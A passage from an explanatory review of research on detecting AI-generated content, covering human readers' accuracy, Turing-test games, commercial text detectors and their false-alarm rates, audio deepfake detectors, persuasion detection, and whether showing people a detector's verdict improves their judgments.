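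Readers who judged two passages side by side were right 65.1% of the time with feedback and 55.5% without it. Pairs are easier to judge than single texts, so these figures correspond to roughly 61% and 54% for one text alone. The group that received feedback improved during the session, while the other group did not.

Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.19) and without it (4.30), but feedback made confidence a better guide to accuracy. People without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and fewer than half of their most confident answers were correct. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were usually right.

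Feedback also seems to have weakened some false beliefs. Participants found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of the pairs, but tended to assume the more readable passage was human. This assumption was weaker in the feedback group. Readers without feedback also seemed to expect AI to write in a formal, static style, which helped them only when GPT-4o wrote that way.

The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to other models. All the AI passages came from GPT-4o, set to always choose the most likely next word, which can make text repetitive. In one example, the narrator lists one thing after another that he loves about mushrooms. Learning to spot this kind of repetition may help little with a newer model, much as looking at length helped Zhao's readers little.

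### When a person and a chatbot write together

The studies so far assume that each text has a single author, but many people now write with a chatbot. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces for and against remote work and gave them all the same AI assistant. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyze their submission, and nine did not. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one from each group, and chose which was "written by a human." They did not know that both writers had access to AI. The judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

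Tabach concludes that the warning changed the writing in a way that people noticed but that measures such as sentence length and word variety did not capture. The evidence is thin. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the rate for warned writers falls to about 52%, which is not significantly different from 50% even if every comparison is treated as independent. The comparisons were not independent, because the same 41 pieces appeared repeatedly. Judges also read only a 150-word preview in about three-quarters of the comparisons.

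The experiment is more useful as an example of mixed authorship. Most writers in both groups pasted in the chatbot's text almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median score was 0.98 for unwarned writers and 0.95 for warned ones. In most comparisons, a chatbot had supplied much of both texts, so neither of the judges' two possible answers was correct.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) makes the question clearer by separating who had the ideas from who wrote the prose. A campaign worker who asks a model for the most persuasive argument and then explains it in their own words produces human prose with AI ideas. A volunteer who asks a model to polish a personal letter ends up with AI prose and human ideas. A reader who labels the campaign worker's text "human" is right about the wording but wrong about where the argument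 came from.

There is also no agreement on how much AI editing makes a text AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose. In the most lightly edited version of one collection they use, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. The commercial detector Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. Flagging a very lightly edited essay would therefore count as a hit under the first definition but could count as a false alarm under the second.

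Human editing doesn't necessarily remove the model's style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes an experiment in which 81 people edited AI text. Their edits moved the text toward their own style, but it remained closer to the model's writing than to what they wrote without help. A friend might still recognize the writer's voice and not suspect that AI wrote the first draft.

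### Conversations with a hidden partner

In a conversation, people can ask questions and test their suspicions, which might help them identify AI. Researchers study this with versions of the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 49.7% of games with the most successful prompt, compared with 66% for real people. If "AI" verdicts on GPT-4 count as hits, this is a d' of about 0.4. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, passed as human in 22% of games.

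In 2025 the same researchers ran five-minute tests in which each interrogator talked to a person and a model at the same time and had to say which was which. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human in 73% of its games when a prompt told it to adopt a persona. Interrogators who guessed would have chosen the model half the time, so people must have noticed differences but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, much like the people who judged the online profiles. The results depend strongly on the prompt, so the 73% does not describe an ordinary chatbot and is more relevant to one deliberately set up to pass as a person.

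*Who are you?* also describes an earlier and much larger game in which people did better. More than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot, then guessed which it was. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot.

In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen warns that many people would like to use bots to persuade others to reveal their social security numbers or vote for a particular party. The tests probably understate that danger in one respect, because every participant knew that their partner might be a machine.

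### What separates the good results from the poor ones

Longer texts probably help readers who know what to look for. The articles in Russell's experiments averaged about 625 to 815 words, and readers spent roughly five to seven minutes on each. That gave them time to notice similar quotations or a formulaic ending, which a 100-word passage may not contain. But Russell's inexperienced readers did no better than chance on articles of the same length.

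Accuracy also varies by genre. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a study of poetry in which readers were right 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. In a pilot study, Russell's inexperienced readers caught 62.5% of AI-written stories, a slightly higher share than for articles. The human stories came from Reddit, where people use abbreviations and capital letters that the model did not imitate, so the advantage might disappear with edited fiction.

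The evidence on experience is mixed. In the Czech experiment, people did no better if they used AI more often. In Zhao's study, frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answer but not clearly better at the other tasks. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that people who knew more about language models or had played more games were more accurate. A possible explanation is that editing AI prose teaches people more about its style than asking a chatbot questions does. Russell's results fit this idea but cannot confirm it, because people who already read closely may be more likely to become editors.

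Even experienced readers can fail when the model changes, as Reader 3 did with o1-pro. All the AI articles in Russell's experiments came from models released in 2024, so the near-perfect score may not hold for 2026 models.

Pooling votes helped Russell's readers, as it helped Mai's listeners, because different people made different mistakes. The readers' majority vote caught about 99% of the AI articles, as expected from their individual hit rates if their mistakes were completely unrelated. Ordinary readers, who share the same wrong rules of thumb, would probably gain much less from pooling.

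## How reliable are the detectors themselves?

The best commercial text detectors make very few mistakes on ordinary AI writing, while some free ones are close to useless. Even good detectors, for text or for speech, can fail on unfamiliar data, such as the output of a new voice generator. A high score on a standard test is therefore a less reliable guide than it seems to how a detector will do on the next message.

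### How a detector arrives at a score

Some text detectors measure how predictable a passage is. The software runs the passage through a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. After "Remember to get your flu," the word "shot" might have a probability of 90% and "certificate" far less than 1%. The software then combines the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of all n words into one number, the perplexity:

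perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and at one in fifty it would be 50. Language models tend to choose likely words, so a low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. The commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and also measures how much predictability varies within a text, according to the research group Epoch AI.

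Other text detectors are classifiers. Developers collect texts of known origin and label each one "human" or "AI." A neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers and combines them into a score, and training adjusts the network until AI passages score high and human passages low. Nobody chooses which features the network uses, so it can pick up anything that happens to separate the two sets of examples. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that it wrongly flags and train it further on them, which they say pushes the false alarm rate toward zero.

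Audio detectors have developed similarly, as Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026) describe in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. Early ones measured acoustic properties chosen by engineers, such as how a voice's energy is spread across frequencies, while newer ones learn their own features. The detector in Müller and Choong's listening game uses Wav2Vec 2.0, a network pretrained on recorded speech, to turn the sound wave into a sequence of features, which a classifier called AASIST then turns into a score. Another approach is to check pronunciation, for example whether the vowels are ones that a human mouth and throat would produce. Sun and colleagues consider this easier to interpret but less reliable for short or noisy clips.

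A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator adds to its output, and a provenance record is a signed history of a file. Either can give more direct evidence than a detector's score, but only if the maker of the generator or the file cooperates. A missing watermark proves little, because genuine recordings don't have one and neither do fakes from generators that don't add them. A watermark would have helped with the New Hampshire call only if the voice company had added one and somebody had checked for it.

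### How many false accusations are acceptable?

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector built on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four language models then wrote passages of similar length on the same subjects.

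Detectors are hard to compare at a single threshold because their scores mean different things. Originality.ai gave nearly all of Claude Opus 4's novel excerpts higher scores than the human excerpts, but many of those scores were still low. The best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. With a threshold of 0.5 for everything, Originality.ai missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages.

Jabarian and Imas therefore start from the false alarm rate. In their method, an organization first chooses a "policy cap", the largest share of human texts it is willing to flag by mistake. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much AI text the detectors miss. The ranges below cover the four language models.

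| Detector | AI text missed with a 0.5% cap | AI text missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa detector | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector that caught nearly all the AI text under the 0.5% cap on human passages wrongly flagged. GPTZero missed 100% of the AI text under that cap because it gave about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.7%) such high scores that raising the threshold did not clear them, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. It did well once the cap was 1%. The RoBERTa detector, trained on text from a 2019 model, did badly under any cap. Even with the best threshold for each type of text, it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages.

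These results probably overstate the detectors' accuracy somewhat. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. The human-written passages also came from well-known public datasets, which the companies may have used to train their detectors.

A 0.5% cap may also be less strict than it sounds. If 2% of messages were synthetic, as in the invented inbox, and a detector at the cap caught 99.7% of them, about 80% of the messages it flagged would be synthetic, so a school or an employer would still need more evidence before punishing anyone.

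Short texts are harder to judge, which matters because much persuasion happens in short posts and messages. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false alarm rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI-written ones. Originality.ai returned an error for some of these passages instead of a score.

Some people also use software that rewrites AI text to make it harder to detect. When Jabarian and Imas tested one such product, Pangram missed at most 5% of passages for any combination of model and genre, while GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, depending on the combination. The results for unaltered text alone would not have led a buyer to expect such a large difference.

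### Text in a particular author's style

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from newer models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 297 passages in response to plain requests and another 297 in the style of a particular author. The table shows the number of errors.

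| Type of passage | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI with a plain request, missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI imitating an author, missed (of 297) | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| – blog posts (of 99) | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| – fiction (of 99) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| – scientific writing (of 99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors caught almost everything that the models wrote in their own style but missed 10–18% of the imitations. Scientific writing was the hardest for all three detectors. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific passages, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few passages.

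Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "mixed," meaning partly human and partly AI. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because AI had written the whole passage. If "mixed" labels had counted as catches, Pangram would have missed 18 imitations instead of 30, and GPTZero 26 instead of 32.

Zero false alarms in 495 passages is an excellent result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

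Scientific imitations may be so hard to catch because scientific papers follow strict conventions, which leave less room for a model's habits to show, but Epoch AI's test does not explain the difficulty. Kirichenko similarly argues that rigid instructions, editorial rules and templates make human writing more regular, as people expect a machine's to be.

The imitation test may be more relevant to synthetic persuasion, because someone who uses AI to write an opinion piece under a politician's name has a good reason to ask for that politician's style.

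### Why polished human writing can look machine-made

A detector that relies on predictability may mistake a person's smooth, conventional writing for AI text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) found this problem in many public detectors. One, built on the language model ELECTRA, gave the typical formal essay by a native English-speaking student an AI score of 0.995 out of 1, but gave a set of unusually unpredictable AI texts a typical score of 0.105. At its default threshold, it flagged 70% of the student essays and about a third of a sample of *New York Times* journalism.

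Smirnov's explanation is that training a classifier mostly amplifies the underlying language model's existing ability to measure how typical a text is. Two experiments support this. In one, Smirnov tested ELECTRA before it had any training in detecting AI text. A simple classifier using its output would rate a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the AI text came from an unfamiliar generator. Full training raised this only to 83%.

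In the other experiment, Smirnov compared AI and human texts that were equally typical by the detector's internal measure. The figure then fell from 85% to 58% for unfamiliar generators but stayed at 99% for familiar data. The detector had evidently learned other clues too, but they helped little with a new generator.

Probability theory shows where a detector like this goes wrong. The best evidence that AI wrote a text is the ratio

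p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

The numerator of the ratio is the probability that an AI would produce the text, and the denominator is the probability that a person would. An AI is fairly likely to produce a conventional, well-written essay, but so is a careful human writer, so the ratio need not be high. A perplexity score roughly measures only the numerator, which means a detector that relies on it treats smooth prose as evidence of AI without accounting for the people who write that way.

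Some detectors partly correct for this by comparing a text's predictability with what is expected for that kind of text. Two of them, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did not rate formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing. But Binoculars caught 16% of AI text from unfamiliar generators, while a classifier caught 97% at the same false alarm rate.

A detector's threshold affects how often it wrongly flags formal human writing. When Smirnov set the ELECTRA detector to catch 90% of AI text from familiar sources, it wrongly flagged 5.5% of the formal essays. Catching 90% of the text from new generators required a much lower threshold, at which the detector flagged 69% of formal human writing from a different collection. Combining several detectors did not solve this, because they tended to make the same mistake.

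Smirnov's conclusion that detectors must treat formal writers unfairly to recognize text from new generators seems too strong for the best commercial products. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, a third of which were scientific prose. Originality.ai made 19 false alarms, but 16 were on fiction and only one was on scientific writing, which would be surprising if formality were the main cause.

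Smirnov found one remedy, training a detector on labeled examples of formal human writing. Pangram's further training on wrongly flagged texts may have a similar effect. But four of the six free detectors in one of Smirnov's comparisons overflagged formal writing, which is a good reason to distrust free detectors and to ask whether a product's developers have tested it on the kind of writing it will judge.

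### Are non-native writers at greater risk?

Many people know AI detectors mainly for wrongly flagging non-native English writers' work as AI-generated. Concern about this grew after a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues found that the detectors of the time were biased against these writers. Smirnov notes that other audits have repeatedly found higher false alarm rates for this group. Those results are good evidence about the detectors tested, but not necessarily about later ones.

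In Smirnov's 2026 tests, by contrast, false alarms on essays that learners had written for an English exam were close to zero at a threshold that caught 90% of familiar AI text. At the lower threshold needed for new generators, Smirnov could still adjust two of three types of detector to keep false alarms on these essays at 13% or less. No adjustment protected formal essays by native speakers in the same way.

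When Smirnov corrected the grammar of essays by non-native writers and changed little else, their AI scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times as much as the scores of essays by fluent native writers. A learner who uses a grammar checker could therefore be more likely to be flagged as AI than one who leaves the mistakes in.

None of this settles how today's commercial detectors treat non-native writers. Jabarian and Imas did not report results by native language, and Epoch AI's human passages came from well-known authors. The low false alarm rates in those tests may not apply equally to a student writing in a second language.

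### When formatting changes the verdict

A classifier can also learn clues that have nothing to do with writing. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts that researchers use to test detectors. In three collections of abstracts, many of the human texts had kept the line breaks from their source files, while most of the AI texts had none. In one collection, a program could tell the two apart with 99% accuracy just by checking for a double space.

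Voznyuk and Grabovoy then changed the formatting of AI-written abstracts without changing a word. They gave each abstract the line breaks and spacing typical of the human texts and ran it through three public detectors. One was chatgpt-detector-roberta, an older detector that Smirnov also tested. The new formatting reversed 42–58% of its correct "AI" verdicts, beyond the share that a comparable edit in the AI style reversed. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but this range matches the average fall in the detector's score, not the share of verdicts that changed.)

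The detector was already weak, catching only 32–44% of these abstracts before the change. Formatting affected the other two detectors less. An OpenAI detector for GPT-2 text lost 23–35% of its correct verdicts. The average score hardly changed for RADAR, whose developers trained it against a program that paraphrases AI text. The experiment is therefore evidence against particular detectors but does not show that all of them depend on line breaks.

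It also casts doubt on high scores in published tests. If the human and AI texts in a test differ in formatting, a detector can do well without learning much about how AI writes. Making the formatting uniform before training raised detectors' average score on collections without the formatting clue from 0.33 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Kirichenko found similar problems in Russian. Four language models each wrote texts for the same tasks under different instructions, and four methods scored how machine-like the texts were. Changing the instructions lowered the scores from three methods and raised the score from the fourth, although every text was machine-written. In another test, a small change in how the software separated headings from prose changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human." Two detectors can evidently disagree because they measure different things, even when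 both work as intended.

### Voices from unfamiliar generators

Müller and Choong's detector averaged 94.5% accuracy, but its accuracy varied between generators. It was above 99% for four of the ten families of speech systems but only 83.7% for systems that build speech piece by piece and 84.7% for diffusion systems, which gradually turn noise into speech.

Even these figures may be too optimistic for new voices. The researchers trained the detector on public and internal data, and the game's clips came mostly from public collections, so the training data may have included speech from many of the same generators.

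*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that a detector with the same AASIST classifier had an equal error rate of 0.83% when the fakes came from generators in its training data and 24.84% when they came from other generators. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes the detector misses equals the percentage of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. A perfect detector would have a rate of 0%, and guessing would give 50%.

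Researchers have known about this weakness for years. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which detectors were 99% accurate on a standard test but had equal error rates above 50% on outside recordings. Sun and colleagues still consider the mismatch between training data and real use the main reason detectors fail. But the error rates in their survey come from a 2023 paper, so they predate many current generators.

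*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight public detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten systems, most of them from 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29.0%, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.1. That is only slightly better than the people in Müller and Choong's game, although the clips were different. Four of the eight had rates of 47% or more. One reached 57.9%, which means it tended to give genuine speech higher "fake" scores than synthetic speech.

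The test has some odd features. Sharma and Wang limited the clips to four seconds, which may have made them harder to judge. They also added noise, compression and other changes to copies of the synthetic clips, but seemingly not to the genuine ones. Noise lowered the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to as little as 17.4%, perhaps because the noise itself helped to identify the synthetic clips. One common kind of compression raised the rate to 48.4%. But the error rate was high even without these changes, since no detector did better than 26.7% on the original clips.

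Some detectors work well on recordings from outside their training data. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.20% for a large pretrained speech model on In-the-Wild, a collection that includes real deepfakes of celebrities. That collection dates from 2022, so the result doesn't show how well the model would detect the voices that Sharma and Wang used. Larger speech models may well generalize better, but a buyer should ask for results on generators released after the detector's training ended.

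### Can software detect persuasion itself?

Another kind of detector could look for persuasion, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, tested whether persuasion is harder to detect when AI writes it. They started with human texts from news articles, diplomats' social media posts and a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. Human annotators had already labeled each text as persuasive or not. Four language models then produced new versions of the persuasive texts, some with stronger and some with subtler persuasion. The models also wrote persuasive texts freely from a short factual summary.

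The same four models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged which texts were persuasive. Modzelewski and colleagues measured their success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive) and recall (the share of persuasive texts that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect judge scores 1. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that called everything persuasive would score 0.67.

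The judges scored 0.74–0.76 on the human-written news and diplomats' posts, slightly better than that simple program. On the Reddit posts they scored only 0.62–0.67, no better than if they had called every post persuasive. This may be partly because persuasion is hard to define in a forum where nearly everyone is arguing.

AI persuasion was easier to spot when it was obvious. Compared with the human originals, detection scores were about 10% higher for texts the models wrote freely, 5% higher for versions with stronger persuasion, and about 20% lower for subtle versions, where GPT-4.1 Mini's score on news fell from 0.74 to 0.40. The pattern was the same in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian.

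The wording helps explain the difference. The stronger versions contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more" and "best," while the subtle ones used "might" more often and relied on plain statements. The judges seem to have responded mainly to obvious signs of persuasion.

It is less clear how many of the subtle texts the judges should have caught. Two trained annotators checked a sample of 400 AI texts and agreed that nearly all were persuasive and followed the instructions. But nobody measured whether the texts changed readers' minds, and some of the subtle ones may have been less persuasive. The judges were also fairly small or older models, and newer ones might do better.

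Even a perfect persuasion detector would have limited use as a warning, because it would flag both a health department's flu-shot reminder and a scammer's plea for money.

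## Does showing people a detector's verdict make them more accurate?

People usually become more accurate when they see a detector's verdict, but they remain less accurate than a good detector alone. In a trial with cloned voices, for example, listeners' accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.4% when they saw the verdict of software that scored 87.7%. The best evidence comes from video and from older voice and text generators, so the exact figures may not hold for current voice and text generators.

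### Two standards of success

Augmentation means that a person with a detector does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either one alone. Suppose a reader labels 60 of 100 texts correctly, a detector labels 80 correctly, and the reader gets 75 right after seeing the detector's verdicts. This is augmentation because the reader gained 15 points, but it isn't synergy because the reader would have done better by copying the detector every time.

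Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that augmentation is a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision. Otherwise, synergy is the better test, because without it either the person or the AI would be more accurate working alone.

Simple arithmetic shows what each standard demands. If people keep their answer whenever the detector agrees with them, only the disagreements matter, and in a real-or-fake task exactly one side of each disagreement is right. Counting only disagreements,

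accuracy together = person's accuracy + (correct verdicts accepted − wrong verdicts accepted) / all items

accuracy together = detector's accuracy + (wrong verdicts rejected − correct verdicts rejected) / all items

Seeing a detector's verdicts makes people more accurate only if they accept more correct verdicts than wrong ones, which is fairly easy with a decent detector. To be more accurate than the detector, they must also reject more wrong verdicts than correct ones. That is hard when the detector is much better than they are, because the person is wrong in most disagreements.

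### A video experiment that seemed to show synergy

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) used a procedure that later researchers have followed. Participants watched ten-second clips of unknown actors, half of them with digitally altered faces, and moved a slider to show how confident they were that each clip was real or fake. They then saw a computer vision model's estimate of the probability that the clip was fake, and could move the slider again. The model had beaten 2,115 other entries in a $1 million detection competition.

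The 304 paid participants each judged about 20 videos, mostly from a random sample of 50 competition videos. On that sample, their accuracy rose from 66% to 73% after they saw the model's output. The model alone was right about 80% of the same videos, so individual participants improved with its help but remained less accurate than the model.

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that people with the model were more accurate than either alone. Comparing the model's reported accuracy of 65% with the participants' 73% would misleadingly suggest synergy, because the 65% covers all 4,000 of the competition's test videos, while people judged only 50 of them, on which the model happened to do unusually well.

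The abstract's claim does hold for groups. When Groh and colleagues averaged participants' answers to each video, the paid participants' average was right on about 76% of the videos, close to the model's 80%. After participants had seen the model's output, their average answers separated real from fake videos better than either the model or the unaided average did.

Near-equal accuracy helps because neither side is then right much more often when the two disagree. They also have to make different mistakes, since an adviser who is wrong about the same videos cannot correct any errors. In this experiment, the model and the participants' average were both wrong on only two of the 50 videos. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right about the other 48, or 96%.

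People and the model seem to have relied on different clues. Covering an actor's eyes or splitting the face horizontally made people less accurate but did not significantly affect the model. The model did slightly better on blurry, grainy and dark videos, but much worse at recognizing real videos when a second person was in the picture. People identified 57% of the fakes and the model identified 84%, although both recognized about three-quarters of the real videos.

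Synergy is not always worth aiming for. When the model was right, participants' revisions made them 10.4% more accurate on average, and when it was wrong or undecided, the revisions made them 2.7% less accurate. If people had responded the same way to a model that was right only 65% of the time, their accuracy would have risen from 66% to roughly 72%. That would count as synergy because it is higher than either people or the model would have achieved alone, but it is no higher than people achieved with the better model they actually used.

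### What happened when the model was wrong

Participants did not simply defer to the model. They moved the slider in only 24% of trials, and in 12% of trials they crossed the midpoint between "real" and "fake." They typically spent 22 seconds on their first answer and 3 seconds on the revision.

The model's confident errors misled many participants. It gave fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin a 2% and an 8% probability of being fake, respectively. After participants saw these figures, the share who recognized the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share who recognized the Putin video as fake fell from 70% to 55%.

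The two political fakes used lip-syncing, whereas Groh and colleagues suggest that the model's training had prepared it for swapped faces. Participants could also consider whether Kim or Putin would speak English or say such a thing, which the model could not do. Two videos are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a fake of a politician made with an unfamiliar tool resembles the New Hampshire call much more than a video of an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial does.

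A detector may also help people less than its accuracy suggests. In a 2022 study by Boyd and colleagues, people who worked with a 90% accurate model reached only 63% accuracy, as cited by Josephs, Fosco and Oliva in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024).

Josephs and colleagues used a video experiment to test how much the presentation of a verdict matters. Every verdict was correct, so rejecting one was always a mistake. Some of the 298 participants read a sentence giving the model's verdict of real or fake. Others saw the video again, with the face visibly rippling and warping if it was a fake. Participants still missed some of the more convincing fakes. The distorted faces changed people's answers more often than the sentence did, and they led to higher accuracy on fakes of medium and high difficulty.

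The distortion also worked when fakes were rare. In a separate experiment, people caught 73% of undistorted fakes when half the videos were fake, but only 55% when one in five was. With the distortion, they caught about 95% in both cases. However, a real detector would sometimes distort genuine videos too. When fakes are rare, these false alarms could do more harm than written ones, which people find easier to ignore.

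### A vocal test for suspicious callers

The most detailed evidence for speech comes from *PITCH* (Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a bank employee suspects that a caller is using software to sound like a customer. The employee asks the caller to do something unusual with their voice, such as whisper a sentence, say it with a hand cupped over the mouth, or speak while music plays. This takes about six seconds. Software that converts one voice into another during a call often handles such tasks badly, because it was trained mainly on ordinary speech and does not model a physical mouth and throat.

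One hundred people recorded 18,600 clips of ordinary speech and 20 such tasks. A voice converter called FreeVC then produced 1.6 million fakes from them. To tell the two apart, Mittal and colleagues gave each clip a degradation score:

degradation = ((1 − C) + L + (1 − R/5)) / 3

C is 1 if software recognizes the requested task in the clip and 0 if it does not. L is the share of the sentence that has been lost, from 0 to 1, and R is an estimate of sound quality, up to 5. Suppose a caller is asked to whisper. If the software does not recognize a whisper (C = 0), L is 0.4, and R is 3, then the score is (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.6. A clear whisper with an L of 0.05 and an R of 4.5 scores 0.05. The researchers classified clips scoring above 0.25 as fake.

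Ten of the 20 tasks worked well enough to keep. With these tasks, a random fake would score higher than a random genuine clip about 89% of the time, compared with 56% for ordinary speech and 50% for guessing.

The researchers then tested whether this score could help people. They chose 2,016 difficult clips, half of them fake, with high sound quality and cloned voices that closely matched their targets. The 91 listeners labeled each clip "real" or "fake" and rated their confidence. They then saw the software's verdict, sometimes with a short reason, and could change their answer. The researchers had told them the verdicts were 87.7% accurate.

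Over 8,372 responses, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 79.4%. Mittal and colleagues report that correct verdicts repaired 45.4% of listeners' errors and that wrong ones caused misjudgments in 29.8% of cases. Both percentages refer only to disagreements:

| First answers | Listener switched to the software's verdict | Listener kept the first answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener wrong, software right | 781 (45.4%) | 939 | 1,720 |
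| Listener right, software wrong | 216 (29.8%) | 510 | 726 |

The listeners also made about 570 errors where the software was also wrong, so correct verdicts led them to fix only about a third of all their errors. The 216 correct answers that listeners abandoned made up 2.6% of all responses.

Listeners accepted 565 more correct verdicts than wrong ones, which accounts for almost the whole gain of 6.8 percentage points. But they rejected 939 correct verdicts and only 510 wrong ones, which left them about 5 points below the software. The software must therefore have been about 84.5% accurate on these responses, somewhat below the published 87.7%. Listeners improved but still fell short of both figures, so the trial found augmentation but no synergy.

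Mittal and colleagues emphasize that people and machines have complementary strengths. The listener and the software were both wrong in only about 7% of responses, so always choosing a correct answer when either gave one would have resulted in about 93% accuracy. But the listeners were not good at choosing. When they disagreed with the software, it was right 70% of the time, while their final answers were right only 53% of the time.

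Seeing the detector's verdict helped most where listeners were least accurate without it. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.7% on ordinary speech and from 58.5% to 71.3% on sentences in a foreign language. It barely changed, from 90.2% to 90.7%, when the caller spoke over a song with lyrics. Adding a reason to the verdict did not make listeners significantly more likely to correct their mistakes.

### Letting the software take over

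Mittal and colleagues also considered letting the software overrule the listener whenever it was more confident than the listener. They measured the software's confidence by how far a clip's score was from the 0.25 threshold, and scaled this measure up or down to control how often the software took over. At the setting they highlight, listeners made 56% of the decisions and the software made 44%. Accuracy was 84.5%, or 84.3% in the paper's breakdown by task.

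This is 11.9 percentage points better than the listeners alone, which the paper reports as a relative improvement of 16.4%. It is still below the software's published 87.7% and only about level with the 84.5% implied by the counts above.

The handover could still be useful to a company that wants people to make most of the decisions, since it costs little accuracy compared with full automation. The researchers note that someone who wrongly hangs up on a genuine caller can't retrieve the call, as they could an email in a spam folder. But much of the gain came from giving people fewer decisions to make. It doesn't show that they became better at using the verdict. (Another option, a hybrid confirmation tree, gives disagreements to a second person instead.)

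The handover reached 88.4% accuracy on ordinary speech, which is puzzling because the degradation score had barely separated real from fake ordinary speech in the full collection. The difficult clips were a selected subset, which might explain the difference, but Mittal and colleagues don't discuss it. The average changes little without ordinary speech, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on this figure.

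It is less clear how well the method would work on a real call, because the listeners judged recordings of single sentences and the researchers did not test voices from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. A newer voice converter might also whisper more convincingly, just as FreeVC coped well with six of nine tasks that earlier researchers had used successfully against an older system.

### Advice about AI-written news

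In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024; last revised February 2026), students at the University of Osaka judged 30 Japanese news articles. People wrote ten of the articles, GPT-2, a 2019 language model, wrote another ten, and the remaining ten began with human text that GPT-2 continued. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, then saw another estimate and could revise their own. In the main experiment, 45 students saw estimates from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and 42 saw estimates from other students. Accuracy affected the participants' pay.

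Fu and Hanaki measured the influence of the advice as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a student first estimates that a person wrote 40% of an article, sees advice of 80% and settles on 60%. The weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5, because the student moved halfway toward the advice. It would be 0 if the student stayed at 40% and 1 if the student adopted 80%. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so the researchers left those cases out.

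The table shows how far the estimates were from the truth on average, in percentage points. A student who always answered 50% would have missed by about 40 points.

| Adviser | First estimate | Advice alone | Final estimate | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29.7 | 27.9 | 26.6 | 0.59 |
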